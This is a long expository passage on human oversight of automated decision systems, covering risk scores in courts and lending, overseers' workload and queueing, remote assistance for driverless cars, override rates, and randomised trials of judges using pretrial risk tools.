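Psychologists study how people combine several pieces of evidence with the lens model, which goes back to Egon Brunswik. Researchers show a person many cases that differ in a few cues, such as symptoms, and record a judgement on each. They then fit one equation that predicts the person's judgements from the cues and another that predicts the true outcomes. Leaving out a term for patterns that the equations miss, the person's accuracy is

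accuracy ≈ G × R(outcome) × R(person).

Here G measures how well the person's weights match those that best predict the outcome. R(outcome) measures how predictable the outcome is, and R(person) how consistently the person applies their own weights. If G is 0.9 and the other two are both 0.8, accuracy is about 0.58. With perfect consistency, the same weights would give 0.72. A formula fitted to an expert's past judgements can therefore predict outcomes better than the expert does, because it applies the expert's weights the same way every time.

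The model works less well for conflicts between interests. A hospital can later confirm whether the mother had a heart attack, so researchers can check the estimate of risk, but no later event shows how much weight the crew's safety deserved. Unless someone has set the weights in advance, researchers can measure only whether the dispatcher is consistent, and she could consistently give the crew's safety no weight. She may also score low on consistency for a good reason, if she responds to something the researchers left out of the equation, such as fear in a caller's voice.

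Overseers may also use a cue only when it is extreme. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, analysed transcripts of discussions among child welfare workers. The workers disregarded mid-range risk scores and paid attention to extreme ones. That may be sensible if mid-range scores carry little information about a family. But extreme cases are often easy to decide, while in doubtful cases a small change in the estimate or the weights can change the decision.

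### How a risk score changes the weights

Supporters of risk scores generally assume that a score improves people's estimates of risk without changing how much weight they give it. *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* (Green and Chen, 2021) tested this assumption on 2,140 members of the American public. About half decided whether to detain defendants before trial. Detention reduces the risk that defendants will miss the trial or commit a crime, but it takes away their liberty. The others decided on government home-improvement loans, where the risk of default conflicts with the aim of helping people on low incomes. Some participants in each group saw a computer's estimate of the risk, without a recommended decision.

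A change in decisions would not prove a change in weights, because the score might only have changed how risky people thought someone was. Asking every participant to estimate risk would have drawn their attention to it and spoiled the comparison. Green and Chen therefore asked a quarter of the participants only to estimate risks and the rest only to make decisions. They used the average estimate for each defendant or applicant as a stand-in for the risk the decision-makers perceived.

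The scores made participants' estimates more accurate in both tasks. For loans, the average estimate of default risk fell from 38.5% to 24.3%. According to Green and Chen's simulation, this should have cut rejections from about 22% to 15% if the weight participants gave to risk had stayed the same. Instead, participants rejected about 23% of applications. At a perceived risk of 30%, they rejected 8.7% of applicants without a score and 18.8% with one.

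Green and Chen's fitted equations give rough thresholds for rejecting applicants. Without a score, participants would reject half of the applicants at a perceived risk of 4.15 / 0.60 ≈ 6.9 steps of ten percentage points, or 69%. With a score, they would do so at 3.41 / 0.65 ≈ 5.2 steps, or 52%. By the formula for p*, people without a score acted as if refusing a loan to someone who would have repaid it was about 2.2 times as bad as a default, while people with a score acted as if it was only about 1.1 times as bad. These figures extrapolate beyond most of the data, since nearly all the estimates made with a score were below 46%, but participants were clearly less willing to accept a given risk when they had a score.

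In the detention task, participants' decisions followed risk more closely when they saw a score. Detention fell by 6.3 percentage points for defendants with a perceived risk of 30% and rose by 8.7 points for those with a risk of 60%. Detention fell overall, but more for white defendants than for Black defendants, who had higher estimated risks. In the simulation, this change in how participants decided widened the gap between the two groups from 5.6 to 7.5 percentage points.

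It is less clear that the weights changed in this task. The level of risk at which participants detained half of the defendants fell only from about 46% to 45%. Participants may have applied much the same threshold more consistently. People who see the same score probably also agree more about the risk, which could make their decisions appear to follow the average estimate more closely. Green and Chen report that their data rule out some other explanations, such as greater confidence in the estimates.

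Participants did not seem to notice the effect. Those who saw a score gave risk more weight in their decisions but expressed less support for basing decisions on risk, so asking them how they decided would not have revealed the shift. The experiment took place online in May 2020, and judges or loan officers might react differently. Still, designers of overseers' screens have reason to be careful. If ambulance software displays the probability of a heart attack but nothing about the roads, dispatchers may unintentionally give the crew's safety less weight.

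### Judges who were lenient with young defendants

*Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) examines real decisions by judges in Virginia. In the early 2000s, the state's courts began using risk scores when sentencing people for nonviolent felonies. People who scored below a cutoff were recommended for an alternative to jail or prison, but judges could ignore the recommendation.

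The scores influenced sentences without determining them. Defendants just below the cutoff were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison than those just above it, although their risks were almost the same. But fewer than half of the defendants the system recommended for an alternative got one.

To test whether judges departed from the scores because they knew more about the risk, Stevenson and Doleac built their own risk score. They found no link between it and the departures. The defendant's age had a much clearer effect. Defendants under 23 were 6 to 7 percentage points more likely to avoid jail or prison than older defendants with the same risk score and the same recommended sentence under the general guidelines. This held for both low-risk defendants, 44% of whom avoided jail or prison, and higher-risk defendants, 16% of whom did.

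Young people reoffend more often, so youth raises the risk score. But American courts have long treated youth as a reason for leniency, because young people are more impulsive and less to blame, and so deserve less punishment. The judges' leniency would count as a mistake if they were assessed only on prediction, but Stevenson and Doleac think it more likely that the judges were pursuing a different aim.

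After the courts introduced the scores, the chance of incarceration for young defendants rose by 4 percentage points relative to older ones. In a simulation in which judges fully complied with the scores, the increase was 15 points.

The same freedom also allowed unequal treatment by race. In the highest risk category, judges were about three percentage points less likely to spare Black defendants jail or prison than white defendants with similar scores and recommended sentences. No accepted aim of sentencing explains this difference. Several judges also told the researchers that releasing someone who then reoffends has worse consequences for the judge than locking up someone who would not have reoffended. In the formula for p*, this adds damage to the judge's own career to the harm of a mistaken release.

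Some departures may not have involved deliberate weighing. Prison Policy Initiative's *Breaking open the "black box"* (2018) cites a survey in which only 29% of Virginia judges were "very familiar" with their risk tool. A judge who does not know that the score already includes age cannot properly decide how much more weight to give age.

These figures come from a working paper. In the abstract of the published version, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) still describe the departures as systematic and suggestive of other aims. They add that strict adherence would have reduced incarceration overall but increased sentences for young people. Tulane University's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders* summarises another study of more than 50,000 convictions in Virginia, which also found that judges who used the scores appeared to discriminate against Black offenders.

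### Fairness and the employer's interests

Overseers can weigh safety, health and fundamental rights badly even if they know that a system may discriminate. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, ran an experiment with 1,411 professionals in Italy and Germany for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. Half worked in human resources and half in banking, and each chose between two applicants for a job or a loan, 12 times in a row.

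The applicants were real people who had earlier added up numbers for five minutes and decided how much to pay back after investing borrowed money. Each professional's earnings depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had done on the sums, if they were hiring, or how much that applicant had paid back, if they were lending. A third of the professionals decided alone. Another third had advice from a "fair" AI system that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest had advice from a "generic" one that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told the last group that relying on the system might lead them to discriminate.

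The professionals followed the generic, discriminatory system as readily as the fair one. Without AI, they tended to favour women and Germans. The fair system removed the gender bias but did not reduce the nationality bias. The generic system led them to discriminate against women and Italians. Their stated preferences for certain kinds of applicant influenced their choices about equally in all three groups.

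However, even when a system rated one applicant clearly higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by always following the advice. They lost much of the advice's benefit and still adopted some of its discrimination, so neither the warning nor the freedom to override the system led them to protect equal treatment.

In interviews and workshops afterwards, 13 of the participants described themselves as representatives of their employer and did not express willingness to challenge its guidelines. If the company's interests conflicted with their own view of fairness, they put the company first. They also asked for better guidance on when to override a recommendation, and complained that they never learned whether their decisions had turned out well. Thirteen volunteers cannot represent a profession, but their answers suggest that an overseer's judgement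 may be less independent than the law assumes. If an employer rewards speed or profit, its staff may assume that it wants them to give those more weight.

A bank settles part of the conflict between accuracy and equal treatment when it chooses a model, before its loan officers see any applicants. Removing gender and nationality from the banking model lowered its accuracy from 91.7% to 84.5%. The researchers did not check either figure on separate data, so both may be too high.

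Neither this experiment nor Green and Chen's required people to weigh health, safety and fundamental rights in the same task. Green and Chen's detention task set public safety against liberty, while the Joint Research Centre's set performance against equal treatment. A direct test could give dispatchers simulated calls in which the symptoms, road conditions and caller's accent varied independently. Researchers could then estimate how much weight each dispatcher gave each factor, and whether the software's ranking changed those weights.

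### Rights that never reach the scales

Nobody can weigh an interest that has not been identified. *Assessing High-risk Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a report by the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA), examines how organisations identify the interests at stake. It draws on 38 interviews with providers, deployers and experts who worked on systems for asylum, education, employment, law enforcement and public benefits in five EU countries.

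None of the providers and deployers assessed risks to fundamental rights in a structured way. They concentrated on data protection, technical performance and risks to their business, and some also looked for bias. FRA had found in 2020 that organisations paid little attention to rights beyond privacy and data protection. Awareness of discrimination has grown since then but has not always led to action. One employer measured bias by age and gender but introduced no new measures or policies.

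Rights specific to each field received even less attention. None of the respondents in education mentioned the right to education, and none in law enforcement mentioned the presumption of innocence. Software that recognises dialects can help officials work out where an asylum seeker comes from. One provider of such software saw no risk to the right to asylum, but later acknowledged that the evidence could influence the decision. An expert explained that if the software gets the dialect wrong, officials will presume that the applicant is lying.

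Many of these organisations relied on human oversight to reduce the risks. An overseer might notice a right that her employer overlooked, but she would have no training, no information and no rule for weighing it. FRA warns that oversight cannot be the only safeguard, particularly when people do not know how the system works or how biased they may be.

The interviews took place between summer 2024 and early 2025, before official guidance was available and before the AI Act's duty to assess effects on fundamental rights applied. The sample was small, and practice may have improved since. Guidance could help by naming the rights most likely to matter in each field. One expert's organisation already uses a questionnaire covering 50 fundamental rights. It first asks what a system does so that it can leave out the irrelevant ones.

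### Who should set the weights

An organisation has good reasons to leave the weighing to the overseer. She can respond to facts that no rule anticipated, and a mistake of hers affects one person rather than everyone covered by a fixed rule. The Virginia judges, for example, protected young people from a score that counted their age only against them. Some conflicts are also too unusual for the organisation to write a sensible rule in advance.

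If weights are fixed in advance, people can read them, challenge them in court and vote against the politicians who chose them. Green and Chen object that the shifts in their experiment would amount to a change in public policy without debate. With fixed weights, the overseer also doesn't have to decide in 20 seconds how much safety, health and rights should each count. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's study asked for this kind of help.

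However, publishing a formula does not necessarily settle the conflict. Some American courts use a pretrial tool that scores a defendant's risk of missing court, committing a new crime and committing a new violent crime. *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation* (2021) explains that the three scores depend on nine factors, and that policymakers have published all the weights and cutoffs. Anyone can check why a defendant got a particular score. But the law requires judges to balance these risks against the cost of incarceration, and the published weights cover only the risks.

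The case for setting weights in advance is stronger for conflicts that an organisation can foresee. People in the studies often did not consider each interest as carefully as defenders of discretion expect. Green and Chen's participants changed how they weighed risk without noticing, and the professionals in the Joint Research Centre's interviews deferred to their employers. Judges in Virginia showed leniency to young defendants, but less of it to Black defendants.

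Virginia also shows how a rule can fail. Its scores left no room for leniency towards the young, which judges considered a legitimate aim, and many judges did not follow the recommendations. A better rule would include overseers' legitimate aims and allow exceptions for facts it does not cover. The EU Court of Justice took a similar approach to airline passengers when it required objective criteria to be set in advance but preferred an officer's individual conclusion to the computer's result.

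Exceptions need monitoring because a prejudiced or frightened overseer can use them too. Gaudeul and colleagues suggest that organisations review overrides for bias, and EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases. The dispatcher could press one key to record "unclear speech" when she moves the mother up to level A, and add the details after the call. Her manager could then compare her exceptions with her colleagues' and with the hospital's findings.

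## Time, workload and the authority to override

A rule for weighing interests helps only with the decisions an overseer has time to examine. If calls come in faster than the dispatcher can check their rankings, some rankings will take effect unchecked, however good her judgement. Even when she has time, she may not override a ranking because her employer discourages it or because she fears being blamed if she is wrong.

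### How a backlog builds up

Suppose a welfare officer checks automated decisions about benefits, and each check takes her three minutes on average, so she can handle 20 cases an hour. If 15 cases arrive each hour, the average case waits nine minutes before she opens it, even though she seems to have time to spare. If 18 arrive, it waits 27 minutes.

Cases wait because they arrive irregularly. Several may come at once, and the officer cannot save up the free minutes from an earlier quiet spell. In the simplest model of a queue, the average wait is

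W = λ / [μ(μ − λ)],

where λ is the number of cases that arrive per hour and μ the number she can check. For 15 cases, this gives 15 / (20 × 5) = 0.15 hours, or nine minutes.

| Cases per hour | Share of time she is busy | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 3 minutes |
| 15 | 75% | 9 minutes |
| 18 | 90% | 27 minutes |
| 19 | 95% | 57 minutes |
| 20 | 100% | keeps growing |

In the model, one person takes the cases in order, cases arrive at random around a steady average, and most checks are short but a few are very long. The waits would be half as long if every check took exactly three minutes. Surges, such as a rush of claims at the end of the month, would make the waits longer.

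A manager who looks only at how busy the officer is could easily overload her. At 15 cases an hour she is idle for a quarter of her time, which looks wasteful, but three more cases an hour would use up most of that time and triple the wait.

### Slower decisions or shallower checks

A long wait can itself cause harm, for example to a family with no money for food. The officer can shorten it by checking less thoroughly. At 18 cases an hour, cutting her average check from three minutes to about 2 minutes 35 seconds would reduce the wait by two-thirds, back to nine minutes.

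An officer with a backlog of claims is tempted to check them less thoroughly, because everyone can see the backlog but nobody sees that she has stopped opening the medical letters attached to some claims. The errors she misses come to light much later, if at all.

For most calls, the software's ranking takes effect after 20 seconds even if the ambulance dispatcher hasn't checked it, so overwork leaves rankings unchecked rather than delaying them. If she spends three minutes on one call while others arrive at a rate of 18 an hour, nearly one other ranking on average takes effect before she can look at it.

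### Choosing which cases to check

Overseers who cannot check every case properly could concentrate on some of them, but they may not think of this at first. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked 12 people with experience of marking in psychology or computer science to oversee an AI system that had marked student tests. They were told to check whether the marks were valid and identify possible errors, and had 20 minutes for two exercises with 41 answers each, or less than 15 seconds per answer.

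Most of them started marking the answers themselves and comparing their marks with the system's. They found this inefficient, since they still had to read and assess everything. One said the layout of the answers had drawn them back into old marking habits. Some felt frustrated and others useless.

When the participants discussed the task afterwards, they thought it more realistic to check only some of the tests, but they had different ideas about which. One idea was to check unusual answers and those with zero or full marks, where they expected the system to do worse. Another was to look for students who had failed because the system gave them too few points. Some participants preferred to check the answers that were easiest or most fun to mark.

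The choice of which tests to check affects whom the oversight protects. An overseer who checks only full marks can only lower scores, while checking only failed tests mostly helps students the system marked too harshly. One participant who concentrated on full marks felt bad about lowering scores. Another, who tried to prevent unjust fails, had a better experience than the rest of the group. If a university lets overseers choose which tests to check, they may pick the ones they find more pleasant to review.

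Faas and colleagues wanted ideas for better screens and did not measure how many marking errors participants found with each approach. The participants were also new to overseeing AI, and with practice they might have stopped re-marking everything. In the participants' own designs, two of the four groups included a button for finishing the whole task but none for accepting each test. One participant wanted to begin with the marks the system was least confident about, "where they need me most".

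An organisation can also choose the cases by sampling. If 100 decisions arrive each hour and the overseer can check 20, a random sample will contain about a fifth of the bad ones. Suppose half of the bad decisions are among the 20 with the lowest confidence scores. If she checked those 20, she would see half of the bad decisions but would always miss the ones with high confidence scores. She could divide her time between the two methods.

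The EDPS's TechDispatch report, *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), recommends sampling more decisions for review where risk is high or the system's confidence is low, and making the sample varied enough to reveal problems affecting particular groups. It warns that people usually review sampled decisions after they take effect. The review may then come too late to help the person concerned, and someone whose case is not sampled may never learn of an error.

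### One person and several machines

Robotics researchers have a simple formula for the largest number of machines that one person can look after:

N = neglect time / interaction time + 1.

Neglect time is how long a machine can run acceptably without attention, and interaction time is how long a person needs to get it running again. If a delivery robot runs for ten minutes at a time and then needs 30 seconds of help, one person can look after 10 / 0.5 + 1 = 21 robots. The 1 is the robot she is helping while the other 20 run on their own.

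The formula assumes that the robots are alike, that their requests are perfectly spaced, and that the person switches between them instantly and never rests. If she needs another 30 seconds to understand each new scene, she can look after only 10 / 1 + 1 = 11 robots. If the requests from 21 robots came at random, a stopped robot would wait about 1.6 minutes on average for its 30 seconds of help. The formula therefore gives an upper limit, and an employer who staffed a control room by it would leave no margin for conditions worse than it assumes.

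It also takes no account of what happens while a machine waits. A delivery robot on a pavement can usually stand still without doing much harm, but a driverless car that stops in a traffic lane may block an ambulance.

### Remote staff for driverless cars

In February 2026 the US senator Edward Markey asked seven companies that run driverless vehicles about the staff who assist them remotely. All seven refused to disclose how often these staff step in, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, published by his office. Motional revealed that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6% now, but not the total number of interactions. Outsiders cannot calculate the neglect time without knowing how often the vehicles request help.

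Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that, as of 17 February 2026, about 70 remote assistance agents were on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about 43 vehicles per agent. If one agent served 43 vehicles, each vehicle would have to run without help for at least 42 times as long as the agent takes to help it, or 21 minutes if each request took 30 seconds. But the fleet includes cars that are parked or charging, and the 70 agents include a team that handles collisions and talks to the police. Waymo treats its actual ratio of agents to vehicles as confidential.

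The number of rides gives a firmer estimate. Seventy agents on duty around the clock work 70 × 168 = 11,760 hours a week, and Waymo's cars were providing more than 400,000 rides a week. Agents therefore had at most about 1.8 minutes per ride, including idle time.

Regulators in China long required about one remote operator for every three vehicles but have since relaxed the rule, according to a post republished by the website Human Progress. That ratio is not directly comparable with Waymo's, because it was a legal minimum for vehicles on the road, while Waymo's covers its whole fleet.

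Waymo's agents are also not full overseers. In its reply to Markey, which his office published with those of Aurora (2026) and the other companies, Waymo stressed that agents answer requests from the cars and do not watch for mistakes. An agent therefore cannot correct an error that the car's software fails to detect. The EDPS considers it a mistake to assume that a system will hand over control in unusual situations. A system may fail to detect that it has reached its limits, or have no mechanism for handing over.

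Waymo's remote agents cannot overrule the car, because its software can reject their advice. Waymo presents this as protection against bad advice, but the software does not always catch it. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey cites a federal investigation which found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after relying on wrong information from a remote assistant.

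### When every machine needs help at once

Requests for human help can come in surges, as they did during a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025. Waymo's cars can treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a human agent to confirm that it is safe to go. They crossed more than 7,000 junctions with dark lights on the Saturday of the power cut. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) acknowledges that the surge created a backlog and that slow responses added to the congestion.

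Philip Koopman, an expert on the safety of self-driving cars, told Fortune (2025) that he saw an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. Some robotaxis were also blocking others. Stanford CIS, an internet law centre at Stanford University, points out that clearing such a jam may require moving certain cars first, which is difficult if remote staff handle each car separately. The surge may therefore have increased both the number of requests and the time some of them took to resolve.

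A company can prepare for heavy workloads by limiting demand. Zoox told Markey that it monitors how busy its remote staff are and, if necessary, takes robotaxis out of service, brings in more staff or transfers requests to another centre. Aurora requires its driverless trucks to remain safe even if nobody answers, for example by pulling off the freeway. An ambulance service cannot reduce the number of emergencies, and a patient with chest pain cannot safely wait, so the service needs more spare staff than a taxi company.

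### Override rates and review times in practice

Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's employment offices used a program that sorted unemployed people into three groups, based on data such as their age, education and work history. The group determined what support they could get. Advisers could change a person's group, but the European Data Protection Supervisor reports that they had too much work, too little training and no clear guidance on when to override the program. Some local managers discouraged or banned overrides because they feared scrutiny from higher authorities.

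Panoptykon, a Polish digital rights organisation, reported that advisers changed the program's choice in fewer than 1% of cases. In 2018 Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled that an Act of Parliament, rather than a regulation, should have specified the data used for profiling, and the profiling ended the following year. The tribunal did not decide whether advisers had checked the program's choices properly.

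Police in Spain use an automated system called VioGén to assess the risk of domestic violence. An external audit cited by the European Data Protection Supervisor found that officers followed the system's recommendation in 95% of cases.

A low override rate does not prove that people have stopped checking. If a system is wrong in 2% of cases, a perfect overseer overrides it in 2%. But the rate limits how many errors people can have corrected. If the Polish program put more than 1% of people in the wrong group, some of them must have stayed there. To find out whether Spanish officers override the right 5%, researchers would need to know what later happened to the women, which depends partly on the protection the police gave them.

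Reliable figures on review times are rare. In 2023 the American news organisation ProPublica reported, citing internal documents, that doctors at the health insurer Cigna had used a program to reject more than 300,000 claims over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna replied that the program speeds up payments and that the reviews take place after treatment, so they do not deny anyone care. The figure comes from journalists rather than a court, but if it is right, the doctors had no time to open a patient's file.

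### The lawsuit against UnitedHealth

A lawsuit in Minnesota may reveal more about how another American insurer, UnitedHealth, reviews claims. In November 2023, the estates of two patients sued the company over nH Predict, a program connected with its Medicare Advantage plans, which are private health plans mainly for older people. Living patients joined the case in 2024. In the Estate of Gene B. Lokken's *Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend* (2026), the plaintiffs allege that patients paid for a proper review of their claims and that the company used the program instead.

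UnitedHealth denies this. A spokesperson for Optum, its health services business, told Becker's, an industry news site, that the company does not use the program to decide coverage. The spokesperson said the program helps staff tell families and care providers what help a patient may need, and that coverage decisions follow Medicare's criteria and the plan's terms. In the *Joint Status Report* (2025), the defendants also reserve arguments that do not depend on how they reviewed claims, including that the plaintiffs failed to complete the required appeals and sued the wrong party.

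No court has decided which account is true. A judge let part of the case go ahead in February 2025, according to Law360's *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The et al v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc*. Law360 also reports that in March 2026 the judge ordered UnitedHealth to hand over internal records on whether the technology was meant to override doctors' clinical judgement.

The court's later *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the plaintiffs until 14 September 2026 to submit expert evidence for treating the case as a class action. UnitedHealth filed an amended answer to the complaint on 4 September.

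### Permission, expertise and fear

The Polish advisers had formal permission to override the program, but according to Gaube and colleagues, authority also includes an overseer's skills, willingness to take risks and sense of responsibility. An intervention must also be feasible, which depends on the time and effort it takes and its cost to the organisation.

The EDPS considers it a mistake to assume that overseers have the authority to decide, or controls that work when they need them. Its example is the Boeing 737 MAX, which had an automatic system that sometimes pushed the plane's nose down unexpectedly. Pilots lacked knowledge of the system and training, so they hesitated or struggled to override it in an emergency. Two of the planes crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing everyone on board.

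Overseers may also defer to a system because it seems to draw on more knowledge than they have. IBM's Watson for Oncology recommended cancer treatments, some of them unsafe, and its providers relied on doctors to catch the mistakes. The EDPS writes that many doctors lacked the time, the tools or enough understanding of the system to challenge it with confidence. It adds that organisations may test a system less thoroughly if they expect people to catch its errors.

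Fear of blame can make an overseer demand more evidence before she acts. With weights of 3 for a needless level A response and 9 for a missed emergency, the dispatcher's threshold for overriding a ranking was 0.25. If she expects trouble with her manager after a wrong override and gives that trouble a weight of 5, her threshold rises to 8 / (8 + 9) ≈ 0.47. She would then leave many dangerous rankings alone. Equal blame for missed emergencies would lower the threshold only to 8 / (8 + 14) ≈ 0.36, which is still above 0.25.

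The examples in the EDPS's analysis show that these assumptions can fail, but not how often. Its advice is still sensible: overseers can use their authority only if they don't have to fear punishment for overriding the system.

### Productivity targets

A caseload target can limit an overseer's power to override decisions even when the rules stay the same. Suppose a welfare officer needs two minutes to accept a decision but eight to override one, because she has to write down her reasons and correct the file. With a target of 20 cases an hour, she has time for three overrides. With a target of 25, she has time for only one, even if five of the 25 decisions are wrong.

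Gaube and colleagues warn that productivity targets can reward people for accepting a system's output quickly instead of examining it critically. Targets for the number of debt notices had a similar effect under Australia's Robodebt scheme. The EDPS describes social media moderators, often employed by subcontractors, who have only seconds to judge content flagged by a system, including violence and child abuse.

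Waymo told Markey that it assesses its remote agents on both correctness and handling time. A computer can time every request, but a person has to recheck an answer to know whether it was correct, so agents may reasonably expect slowness to attract more attention than a subtle mistake. Waymo also suspends an agent's certification immediately after a mistake, until the agent completes more training. This may prevent repeat mistakes, but it could also discourage agents from reporting mistakes nobody else has noticed. Aurora says it does not retaliate against staff who report fatigue or safety concerns.

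An ambulance service could reduce the pressure by leaving overrides out of its speed targets. A dispatcher could then spend four minutes on the frightened man's call without falling behind on those targets, although the service would need enough staff to answer the other calls in the meantime.

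## What human review does to outcomes in courts, child protection and hiring

Giving overseers the time and authority to override a system makes sense only if their overrides improve decisions. To test this, researchers have to compare decisions made by the person alone, the system alone, and the two together. An organisation can decide whether to buy a system by comparing staff who use it with staff who don't, but to learn whether human oversight adds anything, it has to compare staff who use the system with the system alone. The two comparisons can give very different answers. In the GPT-4 trial, doctors with access to the model did about as well as doctors without it, but far worse than the model alone.

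The net effect of oversight also depends on how serious the mistakes are:

net benefit = (bad outputs corrected × harm avoided by each correction) − (sound outputs spoiled × harm caused by each).

Laboratory researchers can calculate this because they know which outputs were bad, but in many court and child protection cases nobody knows whether the output was bad.

### The average result in experiments

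In 2024 Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone published a meta-analysis combining the results of 106 experiments that had each measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and people working with AI. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two, people or AI, was better alone. The difference was 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). If scores follow a bell curve, the better of the two would beat the combination in about 56% of random pairings, compared with 50% if they performed equally well.

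The human-AI combinations tended to lose performance on decisions and did better on tasks such as writing. They also gained when people alone were more accurate than the AI, and lost when the AI was more accurate. One plausible reason is that someone who is good at a task can also tell when the AI is wrong. The losses with more accurate AI are a problem for oversight, since organisations usually introduce a system because they think it is more accurate than their staff.

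The experiments came out between 2020 and mid-2023, so few of them involved anything like today's language models. An average over many tasks is also a poor measure of rare but severe errors.

A 2026 meta-analysis by Wang and colleagues studied people working with language models in medicine. It found possible benefits that depended on the task, with substantial uncertainty across outcomes, according to *From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 2026). This gives little reason to expect that adding a person to a newer model will reliably help.

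Sebin and Karaman Sebin also describe two studies from Kenya that show that an error in a model's output may not lead to patient harm. In 16 clinics, assessors examined 1,469 consultations in which a language model had advised the clinician. They found actively harmful recommendations in 115 consultations. These recommendations ended up in the final record in 67 cases, so clinicians apparently kept them out in the other 48. In 118 consultations, an existing risk to the patient was fully mitigated. A later trial with 9,691 patients found no significant difference in treatment failure within 14 days. The model did not treat patients alone in either study, so the studies cannot show how much the clinicians' checks helped.

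### Why past decisions are a poor guide

When a judge releases a defendant before trial, the court later learns whether he returned to court and whether the police arrested him again. If she keeps him in jail, nobody learns what he would have done if released. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because the judge's decision determines which outcomes they can see.

Suppose a risk score recommends releasing 1,000 defendants, and the judge releases 900 of them and jails the other 100. Of the 900, 90 commit a new offence. If 10 of the 100 would have offended, she chose no better than chance and jailed 90 people who would not have. If 60 would have offended, her overrides stopped 60 people from offending. The court's records would be the same in both cases, because they don't include what the jailed defendants would have done if released.

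Assuming that the 100 would have behaved like released defendants with the same score is risky, because overridden cases are not a random sample. The judge may have read about a threat in the police report, which the score does not take into account, or she may have disliked the defendant's manner. Stevenson and Doleac relied on an assumption of this kind when they simulated full compliance with Virginia's scores.

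A judge may also have aims other than preventing crime, as the Virginia judges apparently did when they spared young defendants. In *Man and Machine*, a review of research on AI in judicial decisions, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) therefore warn against treating a decision as a prediction.

One partial solution is to study courts that assign cases to judges at random. Strict and lenient judges then see similar defendants, so researchers can use the lenient judges' cases to learn what happens when some of the people whom strict judges would jail are released. Kleinberg and colleagues used this approach in a 2018 study. Judges released defendants with a predicted risk of 75% almost as often as those with a risk of 48%. In simulations, following an algorithm could have cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. None of the judges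 had seen the algorithm, so the study compares their decisions with the algorithm's but does not test how judges would decide when using it.

### A randomised trial with a judge in Wisconsin

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analyses 1,891 first arrests from a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, that randomised whether the judge saw a risk score. The score was the Public Safety Assessment, a pretrial tool whose nine factors and weights are public. It came with a recommendation either to release the defendant on a signature or to require cash bail, which the defendant must deposit before going free.

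The researchers counted it as a mistake if the judge released someone who then missed court or committed an offence, or if she required cash bail from someone who would have caused no trouble if released. Court records show only the first kind of mistake.

Randomisation makes it possible to measure the change in both. Because cases were randomly chosen to come with a score, the share of defendants who would cause no trouble should be the same in both groups. Each of these defendants either goes free or faces needless bail, so if the judge releases more of them when she sees the score, she must be imposing needless bail on correspondingly fewer.

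Take 1,000 defendants in each group, with invented figures. Without the score, the judge releases 750, of whom 600 cause no trouble and 150 do. With the score, she releases 740, of whom 610 cause no trouble and 130 do. The score has then spared the public 20 mistaken releases and spared ten harmless defendants needless bail, for a total of 30 fewer mistakes. Nobody had to find out how many people on bail would have offended. If needless bail is w times as bad as a mistaken release, the general formula is

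change in harm = change in mistaken releases − w × change in harmless releases.

With w = 1, the example gives −20 − 10 = −30. The method works only if defendants do not know whether the judge saw the score, because that knowledge might change their behaviour.

Measuring the score's performance alone is harder because the score alone did not decide bail for any group of defendants. But where the judge and the score agree, they make the same mistakes, which cancel out in the comparison. When the judge releases someone against the score's advice, the researchers can see what the defendant does. When the score recommends release but the judge requires cash bail, they cannot see what would have happened if the judge had followed the score. This was true of 89 of the 943 cases in the group without scores. Ben-Michael and colleagues calculated the best and worst possible results for the score in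 such cases, and narrowed the range with data from the other group.

The judge agreed with the score in 76% of cases when she saw it and 70% when she did not. Seeing it did not significantly change her rate of mistakes, whether the researchers looked at missed court dates, new offences or new violent offences. It also did not noticeably help her choose which recommendations to reject.

Following the score alone, however, would have led to substantially more needless cash bail than the judge imposed, and to more mistakes overall about violent offences. The judge alone was the better choice if needless bail was considered at least 0.35 times as bad as releasing someone who then committed a violent offence. For missed court dates, the threshold was 1.63. Below these values the data were inconclusive, and no value from 0.01 to 100 favoured the score alone. Comparing the score alone with the judge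 who saw it gave similar results. The judge therefore improved on the system, which is the comparison that matters for oversight, mainly by not imposing bail that the system recommended.

These are interim results from about 40% of the trial's cases, in one county. The score is also simple. Ben-Michael and colleagues tested the language model Llama 3 too, and it was also harsher than the judge. But it received only the same inputs as the score, and it is far weaker than current models.

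### The same tool among stricter judges

*Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger trial of the same tool, covering 9,855 first arrests in four Utah counties. These judges held no hearing at this stage. They decided online from the charges, a short sworn statement by the police, any criminal records they looked up and, in half the cases, the score.

The table combines figures from both trials. The columns headed "no score" compare the judge's decision with a recommendation that the judge did not see.

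| | Wisconsin, no score | Wisconsin, score | Utah, no score | Utah, score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool recommended against simple release | 36% | 35% | 34% | 36% |
| Judge required cash bail or stricter | 25% | 26% | 82% | 76% |
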